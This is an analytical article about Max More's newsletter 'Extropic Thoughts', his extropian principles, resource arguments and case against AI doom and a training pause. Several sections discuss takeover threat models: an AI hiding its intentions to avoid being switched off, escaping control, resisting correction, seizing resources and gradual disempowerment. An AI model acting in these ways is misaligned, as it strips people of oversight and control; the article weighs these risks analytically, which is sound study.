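# Extropic Thoughts: Max More's newsletter on progress and AI risk

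## Max More, extropy and the newsletter

*Extropic Thoughts* is a Substack newsletter by the philosopher Max More. More, born in Bristol in 1964, founded the extropian branch of transhumanism in the late 1980s. Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human limits such as aging. In the newsletter he writes about life extension, economic growth, the reputation of transhumanism and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. He rejects predictions of AI doom, in which superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work) kills or permanently disempowers humanity. He also opposes a pause in training more powerful AI systems.

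More is an insider in that dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the decision theorist best known for predicting doom from AI, posted regularly to the mailing list of More's movement when most people considered superintelligence science fiction.

### From *Extropy* magazine to cryonics

More says he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford from 1984 to 1987 and received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Southern California in 1995. In between, he started the magazine *Extropy*, which first came out in 1988 and had the early subtitle "Vaccine for Future Shock". Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More wanted the magazine to organize ideas about life extension, space and intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait of the movement, that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the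 web in 1997.

More and Tom Bell later founded the Extropy Institute, which held five "Extro" conferences. *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010) calls them the first explicitly transhumanist conferences. In Britain, The Observer (1995) put the extropians on a cover and described them as a loose group of programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians with no patience for gloomy talk of finite resources.

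The mailing list probably mattered most. The writer Jules Evans, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *To be what you want to be* (2022), said it had only about 100 members, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, Yudkowsky, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher of existential risk. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More, Yudkowsky, the futurist Anders Sandberg and More's wife, the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More, were all very active there in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Yudkowsky was then enthusiastic about superintelligence and argued on the list that self-improving AI could take off quickly. He later reversed his view of what would follow for humanity. The board closed the institute in 2006, calling its mission "essentially completed", but the list continued, and in March 2023 a subscriber, Gadersd (2023), asked there how to found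 a software company. In January 2026 the same four people met online and argued about AI again.

From 2011 to 2020, More was president and chief executive of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which practices cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He stayed on as Alcor's ambassador until January 2023 and joined Biostasis Technologies that March. His work in cryonics bears on his view of AI. He regards death from aging as a catastrophe already under way, so in his view delaying AI that could help to stop it would mean more deaths. At the January debate, Mindplex reports, he stressed the risk of not building such AI.

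### The Principles of Extropy

More wrote down the movement's principles and kept revising them. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) uses "extropy" to mean the intelligence, order and vitality of a living thing or an organization, and its capacity and drive to improve. He intends the word as a metaphor for the opposite of entropy and warns readers not to treat it as a real force. The 2003 version lists seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. He offers them as values open to revision and says they do not commit anyone to particular beliefs, technologies or policies.

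Perpetual progress is the first of More's principles. The August 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, called it "Boundless Expansion". In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, a talk to a religious transhumanist audience, More recalled that he changed the name because some people took it as a wish to pave over everything in the universe. The principle means improvement without a final state. More sees no point at which lifespan, intelligence or wisdom would be good enough, and he distrusts utopias for the same reason, since a perfect society could not improve further.

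The principle also has an economic side, and More changed its wording over time. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, wrote that extropians "see no shortage of resources to allow growth". Five years later he claimed instead that we can continue to find resources, which emphasizes human effort over existing supplies. In both versions he says that a good economic system encourages conservation, substitution and innovation, so there is no need to slow growth. When J. Maxwell Legg (1998) complained on the list that the idea of growth presupposed capitalism, More answered that he meant only a rise in an economy's total measurable output. Growth in that sense need not use more material, and the newsletter's essays on resources depend on this distinction.

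Practical optimism is the principle outsiders most easily misread. More contrasts it with both pessimism and faith. By faith he means confidence that some outside force (God, the state, extraterrestrials) will solve our problems, and he objects to it because people who expect a rescue stop working. The practical optimist looks for solutions, takes responsibility for carrying them out and changes strategy when they fail. This doesn't require good odds, and a doctor can work this way on a patient who will probably die. More had already described optimism as something to practice regardless of expectations when he called it a virtue in the title of a 1992 essay, "Dynamic Optimism: An Extropian Cognitive-Emotional Virtue".

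The Principles do contain forecasts, though. More wrote in 2003 that the coming decades would transform our lives for the better, citing accelerating science and rising living standards. The attitude and the prediction appear in the same paragraphs, and a critic may fairly ask which one More is relying on when he plays down a particular danger. The two are further apart in his recent views. Prisco, an old friend from the list, found him more cautious than before about short-term progress, and doubtful that current AI designs will lead to superintelligence or defeat aging soon. His commitment to the principles has not weakened.

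In 1998 More favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" so long as caution did not stifle advance. He later developed this balance into the proactionary principle, his rule for judging new technology.

### What the newsletter contains

The start date of *Extropic Thoughts* is known only roughly. In June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter's page *Extropic Thoughts* listed it as three years old, with 53 issues. More was publishing it by October 11, 2023, when *True Transhumanism, Part 1* went out to subscribers by email. Two of his AI essays are older. Cannon (2023), in *AI Apocalypse*, summarized "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress" in a post dated April 6, and Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, answered "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" on June 23. More replied to Wood in the comments three days later and promised a clarification "in blog". Neither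 Cannon nor Wood names the site where the essay appeared. Both essays fit the newsletter's first months, but they may have appeared elsewhere, and it is unclear which post came first.

The archive of More's newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, has twelve posts from March 23, 2024 to September 3, 2025, or about one every six weeks, with a gap of almost six months in the first half of 2025. Reletter lists two more, from around November 2025 and the turn of the year, and none after them as of June 2026.

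| Subject | Posts from March 2024 to January 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI and the singularity | Remembering Vernor Vinge; Putting Brakes on the Singularity; The Non-Singular Singularity; From Trinity to the Singularity; The Superintelligent AI Discussion |
| Life extension and biostasis | Failures of Nerve and Imagination; USA Life Expectancy Hits New High; Should You Take Experimental Life Extension Drugs? |
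| Population and resources | Limits of Limits to Growth; Peak Stuff |
| Transhumanism and its opponents | The Voice of the Void; More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism |
| Personal | My Substack Summer; Talking to My 1980 Self About the Future |

Five of the fourteen posts are about AI, counting the obituary of Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularized the singularity (a predicted break in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence). The share has risen, and four of the five posts since June 2025 are about AI. Subtracting the fourteen from Reletter's total leaves 39 issues before late March 2024. If the directory's figures are about right, More wrote nearly every week in the first year and then slowed sharply, so most of the newsletter dates from the months when the public argument over a pause was most intense.

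"True Transhumanism" began in that first year. The series updates More's side of a 2008 debate with critics of transhumanism, and he planned it as a list of corrections. He wrote that transhumanism is about continual improvement rather than perfection, and about trying to shape better futures rather than predicting specific ones. He also denied that it aims at "a machine god to rule us" and distinguished it from Singularitarianism, which centers on the singularity. The September 2025 post on the journalist Matt Taibbi makes similar corrections. Prisco describes the series as ongoing.

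More calls codifying transhumanism "my job more than anyone else's", and he has a case, since he introduced the word in its modern sense in 1990. A scholarly article, *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, calls the effort futile, arguing that More is defending an essentialist version of a movement in which Bostrom and other thinkers now have more influence than he does. The criticism is a good one when applied to the AI dispute, because Yudkowsky came out of the same movement, so appealing to what transhumanism truly is cannot settle whether superintelligence would be safe.

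### Population and resources

The two most-liked essays in the archive, with 28 likes each, are not about AI. One of them, *Limits of Limits to Growth* (April 2024), begins with Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that food supply grows by addition (1, 2, 3, 4) and population by multiplication (1, 2, 4, 8), so that hunger always returns. World population has since grown from about one billion to more than eight billion. More points out that the percentage of people starving fell over the same period, and that calories per person have risen along with population.

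Most of the essay is about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book in the tradition of Malthus, written for a group called the Club of Rome. *The Limits to Growth* uses a computer model, World3, to simulate population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, which assumes no great change in how the world works, resources in 1970 are still at about 95 percent of their 1900 level. Then they plunge, growth stops, and population falls well before 2100. Doubling the assumed resources gives a similar outcome.

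More collects serious technical objections. Two mathematicians, Vermeulen and de Jongh, found that changing three parameters by 10 percent each in 1975 makes the population collapse disappear. A team at Sussex University ran the models from 1850 to 1900, and they produced collapses that had not occurred. In World3, population, capital and pollution can grow exponentially, while technology improves only in single steps, if at all.

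His positive argument is about prices, and he takes much of it from the economist Julian Simon. When copper grows scarce, its price rises. Miners then look for new deposits, recyclers recover more scrap, and manufacturers use less copper or switch to something else. What counts as a resource also changes, as when shipbuilders who had worried about timber began building in iron. Dennis Meadows, who led the *Limits* project, had estimated that aluminum would run out in 49 years, or by 2021, but it is more affordable now than when he made the estimate. The argument restates the 1998 principle of conservation, substitution and innovation, now with half a century of data. The data on metals and food support More.

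More is less reliable on what the 1972 book recommends. He says that the runs without a collapse keep "everyone poor and hungry", partly because they cut resource consumption to a quarter of its 1970 value. The book applies that cut to the resources used per unit of industrial output, so it calls for greater efficiency. Its stabilized world has about three times the average world income of the time and more than twice the food per person. This correction doesn't affect More's other complaint, that holding population and investment steady everywhere would take coercion.

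The main objection to the essay concerns waste. Prices can ration copper because somebody owns it, but nobody owns the atmosphere and most of the world's carbon emissions carry no price, so the mechanism More relies on hardly operates there. Nunes, a Substack writer who also thinks Malthus was wrong, grants that the usual charts of growing abundance do not settle whether the climate and the oceans can absorb the effects of eight billion richer people. More dismisses this problem in the essay. A 2020 study by Gaya Herrington found that the data since 1972 best fit two of the *Limits* scenarios, one of which assumes doubled resources and still ends in collapse, with pollution soaring. More replies that "pollution" in the study now means carbon dioxide plus plastic, which he considers no improvement on the vague variable of 1972, but carbon dioxide can at least be measured, and it is rising.

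Another reader argued in the comments that Malthus failed to foresee fossil fuels, which can be used only once, and that about half the people alive depend on fertilizer made with natural gas. This shows how much energy it has taken to escape hunger, but it doesn't mean hunger must return, since the hydrogen for fertilizer can also be made from water with electricity, at a higher price.

The other favorite, "Peak Stuff: The Dematerialization of the Economy" (September 2024), argues against the belief that a growing economy must use a growing amount of resources. Under More's old definition of growth, output can rise while material use falls, if people get more value out of less material. The blog Do the Math objects that every economy depends on finite physical resources, however remote the limits have seemed for the past century. More's answer, which dates from the 1990s and which he repeats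 in the April essay, is that the Earth is not a closed system. The Principles propose space as a source of energy and materials. That may meet the objection over centuries, but it would do little about the carbon already in the air.

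## Arguments from theory: would superintelligent AI destroy humanity?

Two centuries of figures on food, metals and population support More's confidence about resources. No such figures exist for superintelligence, so he has to argue from theory that it would not destroy humanity, as he did in two 2023 essays. "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" (June) discusses how many things would have to go wrong for AI to destroy humanity. "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress" (April) gives reasons why powerful AIs might leave people alone or even trade with them.

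### Eight conditions for doom

By Wood's account, More lists eight conditions in the June essay and suggests that all of them must hold before advanced AI poses an existential risk. More took them from the essayist Rohit Krishnan, who had set them out in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. Krishnan wanted something like the Drake equation for dangerous AI. The astrophysicist Frank Drake used that equation in 1961 to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the fraction of stars with planets.

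| Condition | What Krishnan means by it |
|---|---|
| Real intelligence | The system behaves as if it can truly think |
| Agency | It has goals of its own and acts on them without prompting |
| Ability to act | It understands the physical world well enough to succeed there |
| Uncontrollability | People cannot reliably predict or constrain what it does |
| Uniqueness | It has no rivals of its own kind to hold it back |
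| Alien morality | It does not act in ways people would recognize as in their interest |
| Self-improvement | It can make itself better, so its bad traits grow |
| Deception | It can hide its intentions from people who would otherwise switch it off |

Krishnan's equation has a ninth factor, fast development, which is missing from the eight that Wood copies from More's essay. The equation includes it because slow development would give people time to test and correct even a deceitful system.

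Such a list appeals to an optimist because multiplying the probabilities of many conditions can give a small number. If, for illustration, each of the eight conditions has a 50 percent chance of holding and none affects any other, the chance that all eight hold is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 43 percent. The result therefore changes about a hundredfold depending on whether each condition is considered "as likely as not" or "very likely", and nobody can measure these probabilities.

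The assumption of independence matters just as much. An AI with real intelligence would also be better at deceiving people, improving itself and escaping control. The second factor should therefore be the probability of agency *given* real intelligence, the third the probability of acting successfully given both, and so on. Suppose each condition is still 50 percent likely on its own, but 90 percent likely once the earlier ones hold. The product is 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or 24 percent, about sixty times the figure for independent conditions. If all eight conditions always held or failed together, it would be 50 percent.

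Krishnan recognized this problem. He assumed the traits were independent because an AI could have one without another, for instance by being deceptive without being uncontrollable, but traits that can occur separately may still be strongly correlated. He also cited a lesson from finance, that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", and limited the equation to AI that is "smart enough", excluding AI "so smart that we're as dust". Yudkowsky fears exactly that kind of AI, so More was applying the list to the case in which Krishnan trusted it least.

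Krishnan also drew a different lesson from the exercise. He began it thinking that worries about AI safety seemed silly, but writing out the variables left him "vastly more sympathetic" to the people who have them. Some of the variables have also changed since then. He described ChatGPT as entirely reactive, with no goals of its own. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) cites coding agents that work for hours on tasks of thousands of steps. Their agency is modest, but counting the condition as met would double the 0.4 percent estimate.

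In his reply under Wood's post, More said that he had been uneasy about multiplying. He had explained the method, then set it aside and presented his own list of factors as "obstacles to AI disaster". Wood quotes Krishnan's conditions rather than these obstacles. More's change of approach suits his practical optimism, since people can strengthen an obstacle. A reader of Strange Loop Canon had made a similar point against the comparison with the Drake equation: people can affect how controllable AI is, unlike the number of planets.

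The problem of correlation remains even when the argument leaves out the numbers. Doom still requires an AI to overcome every obstacle, but an AI capable enough to overcome one is more likely to overcome the rest. Without at least rough probabilities, it is also hard to know how reassuring a list of obstacles should be.

### Many routes to catastrophe

Wood mainly objects that More considers only one failure scenario. An advanced AI could cause a catastrophe because someone misconfigured or hacked it, because its design was flawed, because it met conditions its makers hadn't foreseen, or because it interacted badly with other AIs. Wood sorts such failures into four families and says that one should add their probabilities, so each new route to catastrophe raises the total.

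If four independent routes to catastrophe each had a 5 percent chance (again an invented figure), the chance of avoiding all four would be 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, leaving about a 19 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Adding the four chances gives 20 percent, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two routes occur together. Correlation helps the optimist's case here, because if the same carelessness caused all four failures, they would tend to happen together, and the total could fall toward 5 percent.

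*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* provides terms for describing this disagreement. In a conjunctive model, a disaster requires several conditions at once, so it can be no more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The paper's example of a conjunctive model is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's estimate was far higher than Krishnan's, so multiplying probabilities does not by itself lead to a sceptical conclusion.

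The two methods also fit together. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies along each path and adds across paths:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned (its goals differ from ours), and p₄ that an aligned AI nonetheless refuses correction. With made-up values of 80, 50, 25 and 20 percent, the misaligned path contributes 10 percent and the path where an aligned AI refuses correction contributes 6, for a total of 16 percent. Wood's view also combines adding across routes with some multiplying within them, because he thinks that AI alone would not cause our demise and that it would take adverse developments in two or more areas together.

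More replied to Wood on June 26, 2023, and conceded a good deal. He wrote that adding "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks, and defended his list only for the doom that "some voices are loudly proclaiming". He suspected that he and Wood were talking about different sets of risks, and to some extent they were. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could help to kill everyone into five types, according to whether anyone intends it and, if so, whether that is a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. They point out that survival requires preventing all five. More's conditions have little bearing on cases where a state or a terrorist wants the deaths, because the AI then need not have an alien morality or escape anyone's control.

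There is more than one route to the doom scenario, however. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take any of them back. This requires neither deception nor a unique AI. If a route doesn't require one of the conditions on the list, that condition's factor should be 1 for that route, which raises the product.

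The same paper partly supports More. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a terrible disaster would fall far short of extinction. People live in many places and adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, with separate evidence for each. They also reject multiplying the same set of factors for all AI risks, because the relevant factors vary from route to route. More's list works best as a set of questions about a particular scenario, and it doesn't set a general upper limit on the danger.

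### Would a superintelligence trade with us?

More wrote the April essay in reply to the open letter that had just called for a six-month pause. According to Cannon's summary, he also challenged the idea that superintelligence would harm people at all. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

An invented example shows how an AI and a person can both gain from trade, even when the AI is better at every job. In an hour, the AI can make 100 circuit boards or service 20 solar panels, while the person can make one board or service two panels. The AI therefore gives up five boards for each panel it services, and the person gives up only half a board. If they agree to trade two boards for each panel serviced, the person can spend an hour servicing two panels and receive four boards, three more than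 they could have made in that time. The AI saves the six minutes it would have spent on those panels, makes ten boards instead and gives the person four, so it gains six.

The principle is sound, and it holds however capable the AI becomes, except when both parties face exactly the same trade-off between the two jobs. But it doesn't determine how large the person's share is. Suppose the AI learns to service 100 panels an hour and makes boards as fast as before. Servicing a panel now takes it as long as making one board, so it will give no more than one board in exchange, and the person can earn at most two boards an hour. If the person needs three boards per hour worked to cover food and shelter, the trade still benefits both sides, but the person cannot live on it.

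Economic models of AI and wages reach similar results. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), wages rise while AI complements human work, but stagnate or collapse once AI replaces that work and the stock of AI capital keeps growing. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall as AI spreads for workers it can replace, and rise throughout for workers who complement it. In a milder version, the AI industry itself employs replaceable workers, and their pay eventually settles at a constant share of the economy. Wages therefore depend largely on whether any human work remains complementary to AI, and superintelligence would leave less of that work than any other technology. People could still live well on low wages if they owned part of the AI or received a share of its profits, but comparative advantage doesn't ensure either.

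Trade also requires that the stronger party can't simply take what it wants. Thompson has modeled the choice between trading and stealing. In the model, a superintelligence that cares nothing for people needs zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. It gains most by stealing unpunished, less by trading, and least by stealing and being punished. People will punish it only if doing so hurts them less than losing the zinc would. If the AI can see that they would punish it, it trades.

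Thompson then considers progressively weaker positions for humanity. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can flee to one of them, so the AI takes less in order to keep them. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still leaves them something, as a far-sighted autocrat does, because ruined subjects produce little to take later. An AI with no long-term stake in people could seize everything at once, but it can't steal goods they haven't made yet. They can get it to pay in advance by threatening to produce only enough to live on. The worst outcome therefore requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't give a long-term stake in their survival.

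This model is the best support available for More's appeal to trade, but it is less reassuring than it first appears. Human welfare falls at every step. People ruled by an autocrat they can neither resist nor leave survive, but they permanently lose control of their future, which counts as AI doom under the usual definition. The later steps also all assume that what people produce is worth more to the AI than the resources they use up. If the AI could get more circuit boards from the land and electricity that support a person than from trading with that person, it would have a selfish reason to take the land. Yudkowsky has long argued this. In Mindplex's paraphrase, an AI doesn't have to hate you to kill you, since it may just want your atoms for something else.

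### Competing AIs

More's second argument was meant to hold even if trade failed. According to Cannon, More expected many AIs with conflicting goals and concluded that the threat of a singleton, one AI that rules everything, is "greatly exaggerated". Krishnan makes the same point with the condition of uniqueness. Krishnan wrote that competition among agents is the closest thing in history to a smooth way out.

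Competition among AIs can protect people only if the AIs stay roughly equal in power. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. The competition must also be of a kind that benefits people. Competition among Viking crews, for example, did not make coastal Europe safer. In Thompson's model, competition helps because people can move to a gentler ruler, but by itself it does nothing for people who can't move.

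The AIs might also cooperate with one another. Krishnan mentions the argument that several advanced AIs would coordinate better among themselves than with us, but calls it speculative. According to Cannon, More expects that superhuman competition would probably lead to superhuman cooperation. Even if it did, the superintelligences might leave humans out of any bargain, since humans would have little to offer. A world of many AIs would also pose a danger that a singleton would not, the unforeseen interactions on Wood's list. Still, More's argument makes a takeover by a single system seem less likely, and that was the catastrophe most people had in mind in 2023.

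### The debate of January 2026

More was able to put his question about many AIs to Yudkowsky directly on January 9, 2026, in an online conversation without a moderator. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to watch the unscripted conversation among four old friends and had said that it was not meant to end in consensus. The Human+ AI Project, which staged the event, was hardly neutral. On its page, the project calls Yudkowsky's metaphors "weak foundations" and accuses him of turning a possibility into an inevitability.

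According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the seventy-minute recording, More asked whether the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts would come only from transformers, the design behind today's language models, or from any superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that any "black box" method, in which the makers cannot see how the system reaches its decisions, would lead to much the same outcome. More then asked why AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all end up acting against humans, when some might satisfice (stop at a result that is good enough) and others might trade one goal off against another.

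Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", would look the same to you as an AI with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but still won't give you personally a billion dollars.

If indifference is enough, the AIs don't have to agree on hostility, which settles one part of More's question. Thompson gives the usual argument, known as instrumental convergence, that gathering resources, preserving itself and improving itself will probably be useful to a system whatever its final goal. AIs with quite different goals could therefore compete for the same land and energy, with people in the way of all of them.

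But Yudkowsky's answer assumes that none of the thousand goals is friendly, which is what More was asking about. Different training might well give some AIs some regard for people. Krishnan had found it hard to believe that systems would have no particular reaction to the humans who train them and supply their data, although he admitted that nobody could be sure. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat the pursuit of power as dependent on the system and its constraints. The comparison with Gates can also support either side. He won't give you a billion dollars, but he doesn't empty your bank account either, and he would face legal punishment if he tried. People could do without a superintelligence's generosity as long as it left them enough to live on. A slight concern for them might be enough for that, provided that the AIs which had it could withstand those which did not.

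Sandberg partly supported More with an example from biology. Natural selection optimizes only for the spread of genes, but it "totally lost control" of humans, who came to care about many other things. He suggested that AI might likewise outgrow a narrow goal and become richer than its optimizer intended. Yudkowsky replied that nature is wonderful but also horrifying, and he did not want to take that gamble. The example also does little to support More's case, because humans building AI would be in the position of natural selection, which lost control of what it produced.

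Sandberg also proposed defense in layers, each with holes, like slices of Swiss cheese. He conceded that this defense will fail eventually and thought the practical question was whether people could build enough layers. His proposal is close to More's list of obstacles and has the same weakness, since a sufficiently capable AI might find the hole in every layer. Yudkowsky objected that the word "maybe" does not appear in his book's title.

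More told him that the scenarios in that book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were compelling as storytelling but that their conclusion was decided in advance. To rebut a claim as strong as the title, More needs only one credible way for events to turn out otherwise, and he has several, based on trade, rivalry and varied training. He needs a stronger argument to oppose a pause, because many people would think a 10 percent chance of extinction was reason enough to wait, even though it would make the title false.

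## Arguments from history and cost: the case against a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter that brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. The institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems that would surpass GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "for at least 6 months", as quoted in Skeptic. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the letter. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

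The signatories wanted the labs to spend the six months writing safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They also asked for regulation of highly capable systems and for liability when AI causes harm. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. "We need to shut it all down," he wrote in TIME. According to Cannon, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can predict when training will produce a superhuman system, so a lab could pass that point without noticing, and that making such systems safe might take decades.

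More answered both in "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". He called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and considered tougher measures worse, especially bombing data centers and jailing AI researchers. In Cannon's summary, More's case rests on the failure of past doomsday predictions, the likely behavior of rival states, the hardware that would pile up during a pause, and the medical progress that a pause would delay.

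### Failed predictions

Max More argues that people have predicted global disasters for centuries, from volcanic eruptions and earthquakes to overpopulation and climate change, and have consistently been wrong. He thinks we like to fantasize about the apocalypse, which sells books and movies, so we should demand strong evidence before believing another such prediction.

The usual objection is that survivors can only look back on disasters that did not end humanity. If a hundred planets each developed a technology with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, people would survive on about fifty of them, and their historians could truthfully write that every prediction of extinction had failed. They could write the same if the risk had been 1 percent. The survivors can therefore learn little from the failed predictions about how much danger they were in.

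*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay sceptical of long-range forecasts, proposes that risk estimates should start from zero, though it grants that a base rate of zero for human extinction is "only mild comfort".

Taken literally, that cannot work, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* false alarms. Twenty false alarms would leave a chance of 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent. The rule favors pessimists because it starts by treating every probability as equally likely, but it shows that a short record without a disaster rules out little.

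The objection doesn't apply to all of More's evidence. A famine that killed a billion people would have left plenty of survivors to record it, so the failure of Malthusian forecasts does count against the people who made them. It counts less against Yudkowsky, who isn't extrapolating from food or metals. More's list also leaves out the warnings that proved right. Critics of asbestos and leaded gasoline were largely ignored at first, and millions of people suffered as a result. Those dangers were far smaller than extinction, but a fair list of warnings about technology would include them.

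### Rival states and unused hardware

More expected China and Russia to ignore a moratorium and perhaps to use it to catch up. He suggested that AI companies instead keep some of their research confidential to slow bad actors. Cannon largely shares Yudkowsky's view of the risk but agrees with More that a moratorium would not stop everyone, citing falling hardware costs and improving software.

How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. A lab two years ahead of its rivals would still be eighteen months ahead after the pause, while a lab four months ahead would be two months behind. Confidentiality also requires good security. *We need a hardware moratorium now* cites an analysis by the research organization RAND, which concluded that no leading lab was close to keeping out the most capable states. If rivals can steal a finished model, training a better one helps them too, so pressing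 on protects a country's lead less than More assumes.

He worries that chips would accumulate during a pause in training. Suppose a lab's computing power doubles every six months and it trains one new model in each period, so that each model uses twice the computing power of the last. If a pause cancels one model while chip factories keep working, the next model uses four times as much as its predecessor, and nobody has had an intermediate model to learn from. But this model arrives no earlier than it would have without the pause, so the danger is the size of the step, and six months of preparation might offset it.

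*We need a hardware moratorium now* proposes restricting hardware because ideas and code spread too freely to control. According to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new data centers, and at least 12 state legislatures are considering similar proposals. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* raises both of More's objections. Its author fears that competitors would catch up and that new computing power would later bring dangerous systems all at once. The author adds that a pause works only if people use it for safety work, and isn't sure they would.

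### The proactionary principle

More had worked out a general principle for judging such restrictions almost twenty years earlier. In February 2004 the Extropy Institute announced its Vital Progress Summit. Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) named two targets, a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council and the use of the precautionary principle against medicine and biotechnology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey took part in the summit's discussions. More drew on these discussions in *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft of seven rules for public comment. Later versions have ten. Aging was part of the argument from the start. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*, a blog post welcoming the draft, warned that giving up technologies would lead to millions of avoidable deaths.

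The precautionary principle has stronger and weaker versions. Under the Wingspread Declaration, a strong version, if an activity threatens health or the environment, precautions are justified before science has established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The milder Rio Declaration of 1992 applies only to serious or irreversible damage, and only to cost-effective measures.

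More rejects every version of the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), though his criticisms fit the strong versions best. He objects that its supporters imagine the worst results of acting but assume that holding back will do no harm, and that they neglect natural dangers that are already killing people. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction and requires them to count the benefits people would lose. Kevin Kelly similarly argues on his blog, The Technium, that the status quo has its own drawbacks, which may become visible only over time.

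*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) contrasts people who would act and fix problems along the way with people who would resolve the problems first. Max More belongs to the first group, and his proactionary principle depends on someone being around to fix the problems.

### Testing a six-month pause

More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2008) is the most developed version. These are the rules that matter most for a pause:

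| Rule | What it requires | Applied to a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the freedom to innovate | Advocates of a restriction must prove their case | The signatories must show that a pause would reduce the danger |
| Use objective methods | Explicit forecasts, disinterested experts, a devil's advocate | Both sides must publish their reasoning, and AI companies cannot be the only judges |
| Be comprehensive | Compare all options and count lost opportunities | Include delayed medicine, and alternatives such as liability |
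| Treat symmetrically | Give natural and technological risks the same weight | A death from aging counts as much as a death from AI |
| Apply measures proportionally | Restrict only where both probability and severity are significant, and as narrowly as possible | Extinction is severe enough, so the dispute is over its probability |
| Revisit and refresh | Set a trigger for reconsidering the decision | Review the results after six months |

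The pause does better on this test than More's verdict suggests. It covers only the training of the most powerful systems, people can go on using existing ones, and six months is a natural point for review. Yudkowsky's indefinite shutdown does much worse. The proportionality rule also requires decision makers to discount a danger if people could adapt to it, which is impossible with extinction.

The rule on priorities is harder to apply. More puts known threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before remote ones, which favors treating disease over preventing AI doom. But he also puts irreversible effects before temporary ones, which favors preventing extinction. When these criteria conflict, he says only that one should prefer the measure with the highest expected value.

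The review rule also applies to a decision to keep training. In 2008 More added that the review must come "soon enough to take effective and affordable corrective action". If Yudkowsky is right that a lab could create a superhuman system without noticing, nobody can be sure of scheduling the review early enough.

### The cost of delay

The following numbers for an expected-value calculation are illustrative and are not More's. *Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026) describes a common argument that each day of delay in building superintelligence leads to about 100,000 deaths, the number of people who die of aging each day. By that argument, a six-month delay would lead to about 18 million deaths, or about 0.2 percent of everyone now alive.

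The pause costs that many lives only if it delays a cure for aging by the same six months. In general, it saves lives on balance if

*r* × *N* > *D* × *d*

where *r* is the reduction in the probability of extinction, *N* is the world's population, *D* is the number of deaths from aging each day, and *d* is the number of days by which the pause delays a cure. With the full six months, *r* must exceed about 0.2 percentage points. If the cure came only one month later, 0.04 points would be enough.

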